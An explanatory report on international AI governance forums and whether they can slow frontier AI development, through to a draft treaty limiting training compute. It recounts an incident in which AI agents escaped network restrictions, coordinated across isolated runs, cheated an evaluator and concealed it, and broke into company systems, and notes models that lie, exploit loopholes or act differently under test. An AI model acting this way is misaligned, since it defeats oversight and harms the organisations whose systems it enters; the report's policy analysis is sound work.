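# What international AI governance forums can do to slow AI deployment and change developers' incentives

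## What the forums are and where the pace of AI is set

International AI governance consists of the meetings, agreements and institutions through which governments try to set common rules for artificial intelligence. Most of it is recent. Britain hosted the first global AI summit in 2023, and the United Nations (UN) held its first meeting on AI governance open to all 193 member states in July 2026. The hardest part of the subject is frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a few companies build.

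In September 2026 the head of one of those companies asked for a slower pace. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Pacing, the word that has stuck, means deliberately slowing the development or release of frontier AI so that safety work and oversight can catch up. It does not mean stopping. Under Amodei's proposal training goes on, but companies take enough time to make their models behave as intended, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and the entrepreneur Elon Musk backed the idea without helping to fill in the details, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*

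Whether a meeting of governments could do any of this depends on who controls the pace of AI now and what each forum has the power to do.

### From training to wide use

Developers first train a model. They gather and clean a vast amount of text and other data, and in "pre-training" the model learns general patterns from it on thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning then shapes the model's behaviour. The company's managers decide when a training run starts and how large it is, within the limits of their chips, electricity and money. Governments can influence training mainly through the chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes pre-training as particularly sensitive to policies on access to data and to compute, the processing power used in training. Few countries have much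 compute. The United States accounts for roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China for 15%, according to UN figures cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). These two are also the main host countries, meaning the countries whose laws govern a frontier developer.

AI companies usually use a finished model internally before releasing it to customers. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Staff use the model to write code, design experiments and analyse results. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) also lists generating training data and evaluating other models. The internal version often has fewer safeguards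 than the public one, and may have permission to change experimental code or launch training runs. The company alone decides how fast this proceeds, and outsiders can see little of it. Internal use doesn't produce the user reports, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors that follow a public release, unless the company chooses to talk about it.

Internal use affects the pace of AI because it feeds back into training. Kwon and Casper call internal deployment "upstream" of release, since a company that uses its best model for AI research may get the next one sooner. They cite a report by Amodei that AI wrote about 90% of Anthropic's internal code. In the September essay, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build its own successors. The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of speed, and Amodei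 has a stake in the subject as Anthropic's chief executive, though he was arguing for restraint on Anthropic as well as its rivals.

Governments watch release more closely than any other step. The developer chooses the date, the customers and the safeguards. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary arrangement in which developers may give the government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Under the order, this arrangement cannot be read as authorising a compulsory licence.

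After a developer releases a model, the pace of deployment depends partly on how quickly firms, public agencies and individuals choose to rely on it. The developer can still change or withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies once it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work.

Slowing deployment and slowing development are therefore different things. Suppose governments required six months of outside testing between the end of training and release. Customers would have to wait, but the developer could use the model internally during that time to build the next one, and the most advanced systems would keep improving at nearly the old rate, out of public view. A ceiling on training compute would hold back the next generation of models but let current ones spread as fast as people wanted to adopt them. Because sales pay for training,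 a long delay in release would eventually reduce the research budget, but a rule that applies only at the point of sale would slow development only weakly.

On 12 June, ten days after the executive order, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two newest models. Anthropic withdrew both from all customers. *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), from the policy institute Chatham House, reports that the government let a selected group of American companies and agencies regain access on 26 June and lifted the order a few days later. Fable 5 was available worldwide again by 1 July, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The order stopped deployment almost at once, but its terms did not restrict training. Chatham House judged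 that clamping down on models just before release does not control or slow the frontier of development.

### What each forum can do

Governments discuss AI in many places, which differ in who belongs, how they decide and whether a decision obliges anyone.

| Forum | Who belongs | How it decides | Whom it can oblige |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | All 193 UN member states | One vote each; a simple majority, or two thirds on important questions; often by consensus | No government on AI policy; it makes recommendations |
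| UN Security Council | 15 states, five of them permanent | Nine votes, and no veto from a permanent member | Every UN member |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Open to all UN members; companies, academics and civil society also attend | No votes; two co-chairs write a summary | Nobody |
| Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | The experts write their own assessments | Nobody |
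| G7 | Seven rich democracies, with the EU taking part | Consensus | Nobody |
| G20 | 19 large economies, the EU and the African Union | Consensus | Nobody |
| OECD | Some forty mostly rich countries | Mutual agreement | Its members, if they adopt a formal "decision"; its AI principles are only a recommendation |
| AI summits | Whomever the host invites | Each state chooses whether to sign a closing statement | Nobody |
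| Bilateral talks | Two governments | Both must consent | Both, if they conclude a treaty |

The Security Council is the one forum that can oblige states to act against their will. The United Nations Charter lets the General Assembly make recommendations on peace and security, but under Article 25 United Nations members "agree to accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council". In principle, the Council could order every country to restrain its AI developers if it found a threat to international peace. But any of its five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain) can veto such a decision, so the Council cannot impose one on the United States or China, the two chief host countries, whose consent matters most. It can still hear evidence, and Stokel-Walker noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was due to brief it in September 2026.

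The other forums work by persuasion. The AI summits, held so far in Britain, South Korea, France and India, end in statements that governments may sign or ignore. The 86 countries that signed the New Delhi text in February 2026 endorsed several voluntary initiatives, according to Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026). The G7 and G20 have no founding treaty and cannot legislate, so their influence comes from the size of their members' economies. Bilateral talks, such as those between the United States and China, require only two governments to agree, but they exclude all others.

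A forum can still produce a treaty, since governments can begin negotiating one almost anywhere. The treaty binds only the states that choose to join it.

### The Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel

The UN's two new bodies began with the Global Digital Compact, a set of non-binding commitments on digital technology that all member states adopted in September 2024. In *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity*, the Compact's chapter on AI as reproduced by the International Telecommunication Union (the UN's telecommunications agency), governments agreed to set up a scientific panel and start a global dialogue. They also promised to carry out the Compact while "respecting national policies and priorities", so the founding text leaves policy choices to national governments.

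The UN General Assembly later set out the details for both bodies in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025.

Under the resolution, the Panel has 40 members who serve three-year terms. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose their conflicts of interest. The first 40 were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates (United Nations, 2026). Their main task is to write an annual summary report that synthesises existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and they may also produce thematic briefs. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Panel may therefore tell governments that the abilities of AI agents are advancing faster than reliable methods of controlling them, as it did in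 its first report, but it may not tell them to slow down. Its co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, agree with this limit. According to Tanner and colleagues, they declined to make policy recommendations because doing so would politicise the evidence.

The Dialogue is a meeting of up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. Governments and other participants use it to discuss cooperation and share practices on safe and trustworthy AI, human rights, human oversight, open-source models and the gap between countries with and without AI capacity. The stated aim is to help AI contribute to the UN's development goals and to close digital divides. The mandate does not mention the pace of AI, and the resolution gives neither body the power to inspect a company, demand information, set a standard or settle a dispute. Both must rely on existing UN resources and voluntary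 contributions.

The Assembly confined both bodies to the non-military domain. The UN handles military AI on a separate track, which its disarmament office, UNODA, describes in *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. This division is awkward for frontier AI because the same general-purpose model can write business software and find weaknesses in an enemy's network. Chatham House mentioned reports that Anthropic engineers were helping the US National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries.

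The second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, has a somewhat stronger task than the first. Its co-chairs are to consult governments and seek "common understandings on priority areas", which will feed into a later review of the Compact. Joris de Mooij writes in the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) that universal membership makes the process legitimate but also makes agreement on substance harder, and that no procedure removes this tension.

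The mandates themselves come up for revision at that review. Tony Oweke, a former digital adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped secure the creation of both bodies, told Stokel-Walker that governments could reconsider the mandates, and perhaps give them "more teeth", only in 2027 or 2028. Tanner and colleagues put the review in May 2027, alongside the second Dialogue. Oweke's dates fit the resolution, which assigns the decision to the Assembly's 82nd session, opening in September 2027 and running for a year. Oweke also pointed out that governments need not wait for the review, because any member state can propose a new resolution on AI at any time, though that resolution would still be a recommendation.

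### What "binding" means

An agreement is binding if it creates legal obligations for the states that join it. A state that breaks one violates international law, and other parties may demand that it stop or make amends. A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a state or company that no law obliges it to keep. Breaking one is lawful, though the state or company can lose trust or customers. National law is likewise binding on the companies and people under its jurisdiction.

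Whether a commitment is binding or voluntary doesn't determine how precise it is or whether anyone enforces it, though people often use "binding" to mean strict and "voluntary" to mean empty.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, shows that a binding duty can be vague and weakly enforced. It covers models that a large developer uses "extensively" inside the company as well as those it releases. The law does not define "extensively", as Kwon and Casper point out, so a developer must largely judge for itself when the duty begins. Developers also send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, but the law provides no independent way to check them. These gaps matter because internal use is the stage that bears most on the pace of development.

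By contrast, Anthropic chose to keep Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it could detect and study attempts to get around the model's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the policy "carries real costs for us with customers". The rule is specific, but Anthropic adopted it voluntarily and could drop it unless the law required it.

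For pacing, the distinction matters most when a promise becomes hard to keep. A vague treaty might let every party carry on as before, and a precise pledge might restrain a company only as long as its managers stand by it. *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (Axios, 2026) reports, citing an administration official, that before the June order US officials had asked Anthropic to pause the release of its latest models, without success. A letter with legal force then secured the pause in an evening.

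### How an international promise reaches a company

States, not companies, are the parties to international agreements. Even a binding Security Council decision normally has to be implemented in domestic law before it governs a private firm. For example, Australia's *Charter of the United Nations Act 1945* allows the Governor-General to make regulations that give effect to Council decisions on measures short of armed force, and Australian companies must then obey those regulations. A treaty on frontier AI would need similar domestic laws or regulations in the United States and China, and a government could sign the treaty but be slow to adopt them.

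National law in the host countries is the most direct route. Nighat Dad, a Pakistani digital-rights lawyer, told Stokel-Walker that the power to slow AI lies with a few AI companies "and the few governments that host them". The June episode supports this, and shows that a host country can act without any international agreement and reverse itself within weeks. Jeffrey Kessler of the US Commerce Department later told Congress that the restrictions had been a step towards government-wide standards for reviewing frontier models, as Swift (2026) reported in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*. An international agreement could build on objective standards of that kind far more easily than on improvised orders.

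Countries that host no frontier developer have to work through the market. They can set market access conditions, which a company must meet before it may sell there, and a company that wants the revenue will comply. The European Union's AI Act works largely this way. This pressure is strongest when a model is released and weaker before that, because a company can train a model and use it in its own country without selling anything abroad. Large customers and investors can also press a developer, with or without government backing.

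The remaining route is a company's own pledge, which is where Amodei's plan begins. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators continuing access, much like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. The evaluators would see training as well as finished models, so the pledge covers stages that release rules miss. It binds only Anthropic, and only for as long as Anthropic chooses, which is why Amodei also called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. In the plan's next step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common limits to the rate of progress. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult and would need government support.

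## What governments have agreed up to December 2026

Since 2023 governments have agreed to four summit declarations, a set of G20 principles and one treaty on AI, among other texts. None of them requires a government to slow the training of frontier AI or hold back a finished model. Ministers came closest in 2023 and 2024, when they said frontier AI could cause a catastrophe and promised to work out at what point its risks would become too severe. Later texts are mostly about spreading AI and sharing its benefits.

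### The summit declarations

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on a declaration (James and Suleiman, *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*, 2023). In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, the governments recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They affirmed that the companies building such models have a "particularly strong responsibility" for their safety. They also encouraged these companies to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities, but the companies themselves made no commitment to do so.

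On the second day, a smaller group went further. In a statement published by the UK government (2023), ten countries (not including China), the EU and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models for risks to national security and society.

China signed neither of the two texts from the next summit, held in Seoul in May 2024. Ten countries and the EU signed a leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed a ministers' statement, according to the AI Seoul Summit documents (2024) published by the Australian government. The ministers' text, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024), matters more for pacing. Its signatories undertook to identify thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe unless reduced,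 and to prepare proposals before the following summit. An agreed threshold would have given governments a common point at which to expect a developer to stop and fix a model before continuing. Sixteen companies also made their own safety pledges in Seoul.

The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced no thresholds. About sixty countries, including China and India, signed the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, which is largely about access, jobs, energy use and openness. The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. The United States and Britain refused to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice-President JD Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation. The British government said the text gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal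 properly with national security.

A year later, in New Delhi, the United States signed again, as did China. The 86 signatories called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI and endorsed voluntary initiatives, including a charter on spreading access to AI and a shared collection of tools for making it trustworthy. Their declaration has no passage on frontier AI comparable to the one in the Bletchley declaration.

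The number of signatories tripled between the first summit and the fourth, while the summit texts' language on catastrophe weakened. Four texts are too few to prove that one change caused the other, and each host had its own priorities. India, for example, wanted a summit about what AI could do for poorer countries. Still, the United States refused the Paris text and accepted the New Delhi one, which placed even fewer expectations on American companies.

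### The Council of Europe convention

The only treaty among these texts comes from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. Its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* opened for signature in September 2024, including to several countries outside Europe. The United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in 2025. China took no part in the negotiations. Governments that sign signal that they intend to ratify the convention, but it binds only those that do. It takes effect a little over three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it.

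The obligations fall mainly on the state. Parties must make sure that public authorities, and companies acting on their behalf, use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For all other companies, each party may either apply the convention's rules or take "other appropriate measures".

The convention has several exemptions that matter for frontier AI. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also does not cover research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights or democracy. Most training would therefore be exempt, and a developer could argue that early internal use is too.

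Article 16 of the treaty comes close to regulating the pace of AI deployment. It requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each government decides for itself, and the clause concerns uses, so a government could ban a form of surveillance, for example, without restricting the general-purpose model behind it. Parties report on their progress to a conference of the parties, and each needs a domestic oversight mechanism, but no international body inspects companies.

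### Geneva in July 2026

The UN's Scientific Panel published its first assessment in July 2026, the month of the first Global Dialogue. The report represents a broad consensus among the Panel's members, who include two Americans, two Chinese and a Russian, though no member had to endorse every point. Governments did not negotiate the text, so it is a useful measure of what experts from rival countries will accept independently of their governments.

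The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned in its *Preliminary Report* that AI agents, systems that plan and act towards goals with little supervision, are outpacing methods of control. It cited a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. The Panel found "no scientific guarantees" that agents will not violate their instructions, and said that evidence of violations was accumulating. It said policymakers face an "evidence dilemma": by the time they have the evidence to justify a decision, it may be too late to make it.

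The Panel also reported that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed certain levels of risk. These levels have taken the place of the thresholds that ministers promised in Seoul, but developers define them themselves, without standard tests or outside verification. Government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, so assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". Medicines and aircraft, by contrast, go through independent assessment. Testing is also becoming harder, because some models can recognise a test and behave differently in it. Few governments could take over safety assessment soon. Most lack the technical staff, even in rich countries, and 118 countries take no part in the major discussions on AI governance, according to UN trade and development figures that the Panel cited.

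The Dialogue met on 6 and 7 July. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, by the civil-society digital policy project CADE, reports delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 3,000 participants. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and over 4,200 people.

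UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces four areas of "emerging convergence" observed by the co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. First, AI holds great promise for development if countries weigh its risks and build the capacity to use it. Second, gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions determine which countries benefit, and closing them requires sustained investment. Third, human rights, especially the protection of children, deserve attention throughout the life of an AI system. Fourth, no government or company can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to meet. None of the four addresses the pace of AI development or commits governments to anything.

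Even this may overstate the agreement. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, compared the statements that delegations submitted. The EU, Australia and Uruguay based their positions on human-rights law. The joint statement of China and the Group of 77, the largest bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and neither did those of Japan and Türkiye. The co-chairs could list human rights as an area of convergence because they wrote the summary themselves and no delegation had to approve it line by line. The post describes universal access to AI technology as the theme most likely to produce commitments. The statements contained very little about a forum that could keep AI from becoming a danger to peace or security.

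### The September brief and the Security Council

Between May and July, an incident at OpenAI gave governments something more concrete to discuss. AI agents that the company was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got around their network restrictions. They communicated across runs that were supposed to stay separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and broke into parts of the systems of both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. No human directed the individual steps. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI examined the case in its first thematic brief, released on 21 September. The Panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* summarises the brief, which drew on both companies' disclosures and on an independent investigation by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems.

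*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, a 2026 press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, gives two readings of the incident. The first is that the people in charge had neglected basic cybersecurity. The second, which the Panel considered graver, is that the way companies now train agents can give them aims their developers did not choose, and that such agents may break safety rules they understand and then hide it. Better security would address the first problem, but the second is harder because an agent that understands a safeguard may find a way past it. The Panel did not estimate how likely or how near a severe loss of control might be. It reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, as options but recommended none. It did suggest that AI safety might be becoming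 a matter of "collective security", the term for states' shared responsibility to keep the peace.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) disputed the Panel's emphasis in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, arguing that the brief treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and sidelines corporate liability, a remedy that courts already know how to use. If the main fault was careless management, governments could address much of the problem through national liability law, without a new agreement, but one country's courts cannot protect other countries if training itself produces agents that evade control. The incident alone doesn't show which fault matters more, since both were present. Stricter liability would also give companies a reason to fix their training.

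Two days after the brief, on 23 September, the Security Council met on frontier AI at France's request. Britain had held the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States convened the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). The meeting France requested was the first to focus on safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). In the General Assembly's debate that month, 128 of the 194 speeches mentioned AI, compared with five speeches four years earlier.

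France used its monthly presidency of the UN Security Council to summon the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, explained why in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026). Models from both companies had broken into other organisations' systems although the companies had promised better security, and Barrot thought it naive to assume that governments knew of every case. According to a report for Xinhua by Shang and Tan (2026), *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, he told the Council that AI's capabilities must not develop faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. He urged states to write common rules within the UN, strengthen oversight and create a global mechanism for governing AI.

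The invited speakers also made proposals. Bengio called for licensing of frontier AI, as Stanciuc reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026). Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) adds that Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way of reporting them. Altman also asked for fast incident reporting and common standards for measuring what models can do. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, alongside systems for evaluating frontier models and verifying that states keep their commitments.

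The permanent members disagreed on what to do next. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause, and that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Russia's representative wanted each state to set its own controls, within a dialogue that governments run by consensus. China called for solidarity and for giving development and security equal weight. Britain's foreign secretary said that governments must ensure that AI is safe and companies are transparent.

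There is no sign that the Council adopted anything. Shang and Tan described a day of speeches, with no vote and no agreed text. The Council's president can put a subject on the agenda for a briefing without any agreement on substance, whereas the United States could have vetoed a resolution. A month later, Barrot described the meeting as the first step in an effort at regulation that would take time but was irreversible.

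### The Carolina Principles

In the same month, the G20's innovation ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, under the American presidency. They endorsed *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies*, which do not mention AI by name, and issued a longer statement that does. Both texts call on each member to make its own policies and to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies". Members may still take part in international discussions, and cooperation between countries is to be voluntary.

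The principles cover a technology's path from research to sale and use, and ministers aim to remove delays at each stage. The principles favour temporary exemptions from some rules for experiments, and quicker approval for pilot projects. Governments should apply existing law where they can and limit new rules to problems that existing law cannot handle. When they weigh a regulation, they should consider the "opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption", among other factors. For example, a government that required six months of testing before release should count the benefits its people missed in the meantime. It could also count the harms it avoided, but the principles explicitly mention only the missed benefits.

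In the accompanying G20 statement, ministers affirmed that consumers, through free competition, will determine which AI models best meet their needs. They also agreed to identify and address "unnecessary" barriers to market access, including burdensome permits. The commitment on barriers is about supply chains, but it is in tension with any plan to use market access to influence AI developers.

The sovereignty clause gives no government a right to object if another regulates AI more strictly at home, so the EU can accept the text and keep its AI Act. But the clause discourages a common rule. Britain, which presides over the G20 in 2027, hopes the group will agree to a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI.

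### The texts compared

| Text | Is it binding? | Does it name frontier AI? | Could it delay a release? | Does it impose a cost on a developer? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | No | Yes, as a possible cause of catastrophic harm | No | No | Nobody |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | No | Yes, with a plan to define thresholds for severe risk | Not by itself; agreed thresholds might have | No | Nobody |
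| Paris statement, 2025 | No | No | No | No | Nobody |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | No | No | No | No | Nobody |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Yes, for states that ratify it, once in force | No; it covers AI systems in general | Only if a party chooses to restrict a use | Only through a party's own laws | National oversight bodies; parties report to a conference |
| Co-chairs' summary of the Dialogue, 2026 | No | Not in its four areas of convergence | No | No | Nobody |
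| Scientific Panel's report and brief, 2026 | No; experts wrote them | Yes | No | No | The Panel assesses evidence but cannot inspect |
| Security Council briefing, 2026 | No decision reported | Yes, as the subject of the meeting | No | No | Nobody |
| Carolina Principles, 2026 | No | No; they speak of "emerging technologies" | No; they warn of the cost of delay | No | Nobody |

### Which subjects survive negotiation

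Almost every agreed text covers AI's economic promise, access for poorer countries, skills, trustworthiness, voluntary cooperation and child protection. When France hosted the G7 in June 2026, the members' AI commitments centred on child safety, including systems suited to a user's age and joint measures against AI-generated abuse material (Tanner et al.). Meeting such commitments may cost companies money, but it doesn't require them to train a weaker model or give up a lead over competitors.

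Catastrophic risk entered the summit texts in 2023 and led to the plan for thresholds in 2024, but later declarations left it out. No declaration provides for licensing of frontier models, a ceiling on training compute, a compulsory wait before release, a right of inspection or penalties for developers. Bengio did propose licensing to the Security Council, but a speaker can make a proposal without anyone's consent.

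The need for consensus explains much of this. Negotiators begin with a draft, usually the host's, and any government can object to a phrase. The others can then delete it, soften it with words such as "voluntary" and "where appropriate", or make it so general that it no longer refers to anyone in particular. So the governments with the most to lose from a sentence have the most influence over how strong it is. For limits on frontier AI, those are the United States and China. Governments object much less to a promise to help poorer countries build AI capacity, especially if it doesn't specify a sum.

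Governments have worked around determined objectors, but the results had fewer supporters, no binding force or narrow coverage. At Bletchley and in Seoul, a smaller group without China agreed on stronger language. In Paris, France issued the declaration without the support of the United States and Britain. In Geneva, the co-chairs wrote the summary themselves, so no government could block it, but it isn't binding. The Council of Europe's negotiators accepted exemptions for security and research to get a binding convention, which hardly covers frontier development.

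The need for consensus can't fully explain the absence of limits on frontier AI. The Paris statement was issued without American approval and still contained none. Many governments care more about getting AI than about slowing it. If the General Assembly voted by majority on the themes of the Geneva Dialogue, it would most likely demand more computing power and training for developing countries, which would not delay a model in California or Hangzhou.

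Incident reporting is the most likely of the newer ideas to move from speeches into agreed texts. Bengio and Altman both asked the Council for it, the G7 discussed sharing information on incidents, and the United States and China have reached a narrow bilateral arrangement on AI incidents. A duty to report would cause developers some embarrassment and would not delay a release. But governments would no longer depend on companies to decide which failures they hear about, and they would need to know about these failures before they could agree on when a developer should slow down.

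## The case for a binding treaty limiting frontier AI

Some researchers want governments to go well beyond incident reporting and forbid the most advanced AI training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is a full draft treaty for this purpose, with a commentary on each article. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The treaty would prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to do so safely.

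The argument has four steps. Superintelligence could kill people everywhere, whichever country built it. No company or country can remove the danger by stopping alone, because others would carry on. Voluntary promises to stop fail when keeping them would hurt whoever made them. So only a limit that governments enforce on everyone would work.

### A danger that no country can remove alone

Nobody can fully interpret the billions of weights that training produces, so nobody can be certain how a model will act in a new situation. Scher and colleagues point out that models already lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite their developers' efforts to prevent this. People might be unable to correct a superintelligent system with the same faults. Many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%. In a 2023 survey, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences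 saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

These figures are opinions, and the survey implies that most respondents thought the chance was lower, while a halt would certainly delay useful technology. Scher and colleagues reply that societies take strict precautions against nuclear accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. That comparison would still favour caution if the true chance were 1%. Critics also argue that society could adapt, as it has to other technologies, and use AI to build defences. But some attacks, perhaps including those with engineered diseases, may be much cheaper to carry out than to stop, and even where defences eventually prove effective, attackers may get better tools first.

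Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together but let everyone else continue, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) puts the American lead over China at about seven months.

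A leading country could instead slow its rivals with export controls and use its lead to work on safety for a few months just before AI becomes dangerous. Scher and colleagues argued that a few months are too short for a problem that may take decades, and that a system nobody can control is equally dangerous whoever builds it. Supporters of racing answer that AI could do years of safety research in months. Scher and colleagues doubted that early systems would be capable or trustworthy enough. Amodei's account of AI helping to build its successors weakens the doubt about capability, but the Scientific Panel's findings on AI agents support the doubt about trustworthiness.

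### Promises under pressure

A company can easily promise to hold back while dangerous capabilities are far off. Keeping that promise becomes harder as the company approaches them, because customers, investors and researchers can move to a rival that keeps going. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a campaign for international prohibitions on the most dangerous kinds of AI, cites a policy in which OpenAI says it will "halt further development" if a model reaches a critical level of ability in cyberattacks, until it has specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI itself judges whether a model has reached that level, and it can rewrite the policy.

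At the World Economic Forum in 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace but worried that an international agreement might not be feasible. Finke describes a race in which each developer wants, or claims to want, to spend more on safety but expects rivals to overtake it. If that is right, even sincere promises are unreliable, because a company that means well can still fear being overtaken.

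Companies do sometimes keep promises that lose them money. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to remove its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. But losing a contract is a smaller sacrifice than halting development, which could make a company lose its place at the frontier. Anthropic's refusal also did not bind other companies, and over a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their own firms to uphold the same limits. The episode suggests that voluntary limits can hold but are unreliable.

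Binding promises can fail as well. By September 2025, only 57 of the 194 parties to the Paris climate agreement had submitted the national plans due that February. Finke expects states would comply with an AI treaty mainly to protect their reputations, unless they could shut down one another's AI chips. The case for a treaty therefore depends on enforcement.

Licensing, which Bengio proposed to the Security Council, would be milder than a ban because a developer could continue once it had satisfied a regulator. Scher and colleagues object that nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, so regulators couldn't set an adequate test. This objection is stronger against licensing superintelligence than against licensing next year's models, which evaluators can at least examine for known dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

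Critics also fear that the power to monitor data centres and track researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues accept the risk but think the alternative is worse, since superintelligence could give one to ten people unprecedented power. That reply holds only if those people could control the system, which Scher and colleagues consider unlikely. They would want to prevent both a few people gaining such power and humans losing control of the system, but someone who expects neither has much less reason to accept the monitoring.

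### The draft treaty

The United States and China would lead the coalition. At first they would be the only members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus, so each would have a veto. A technical body would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency, its director could change a limit for thirty days without the Council's approval. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other countries to join, partly because only members could have large numbers of AI chips. The other members would have little say, though, because the Council could amend the treaty without their consent.

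The main limits apply to the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run.

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in writing beforehand, and developers may use only techniques on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training, above 10²³ FLOP, of a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

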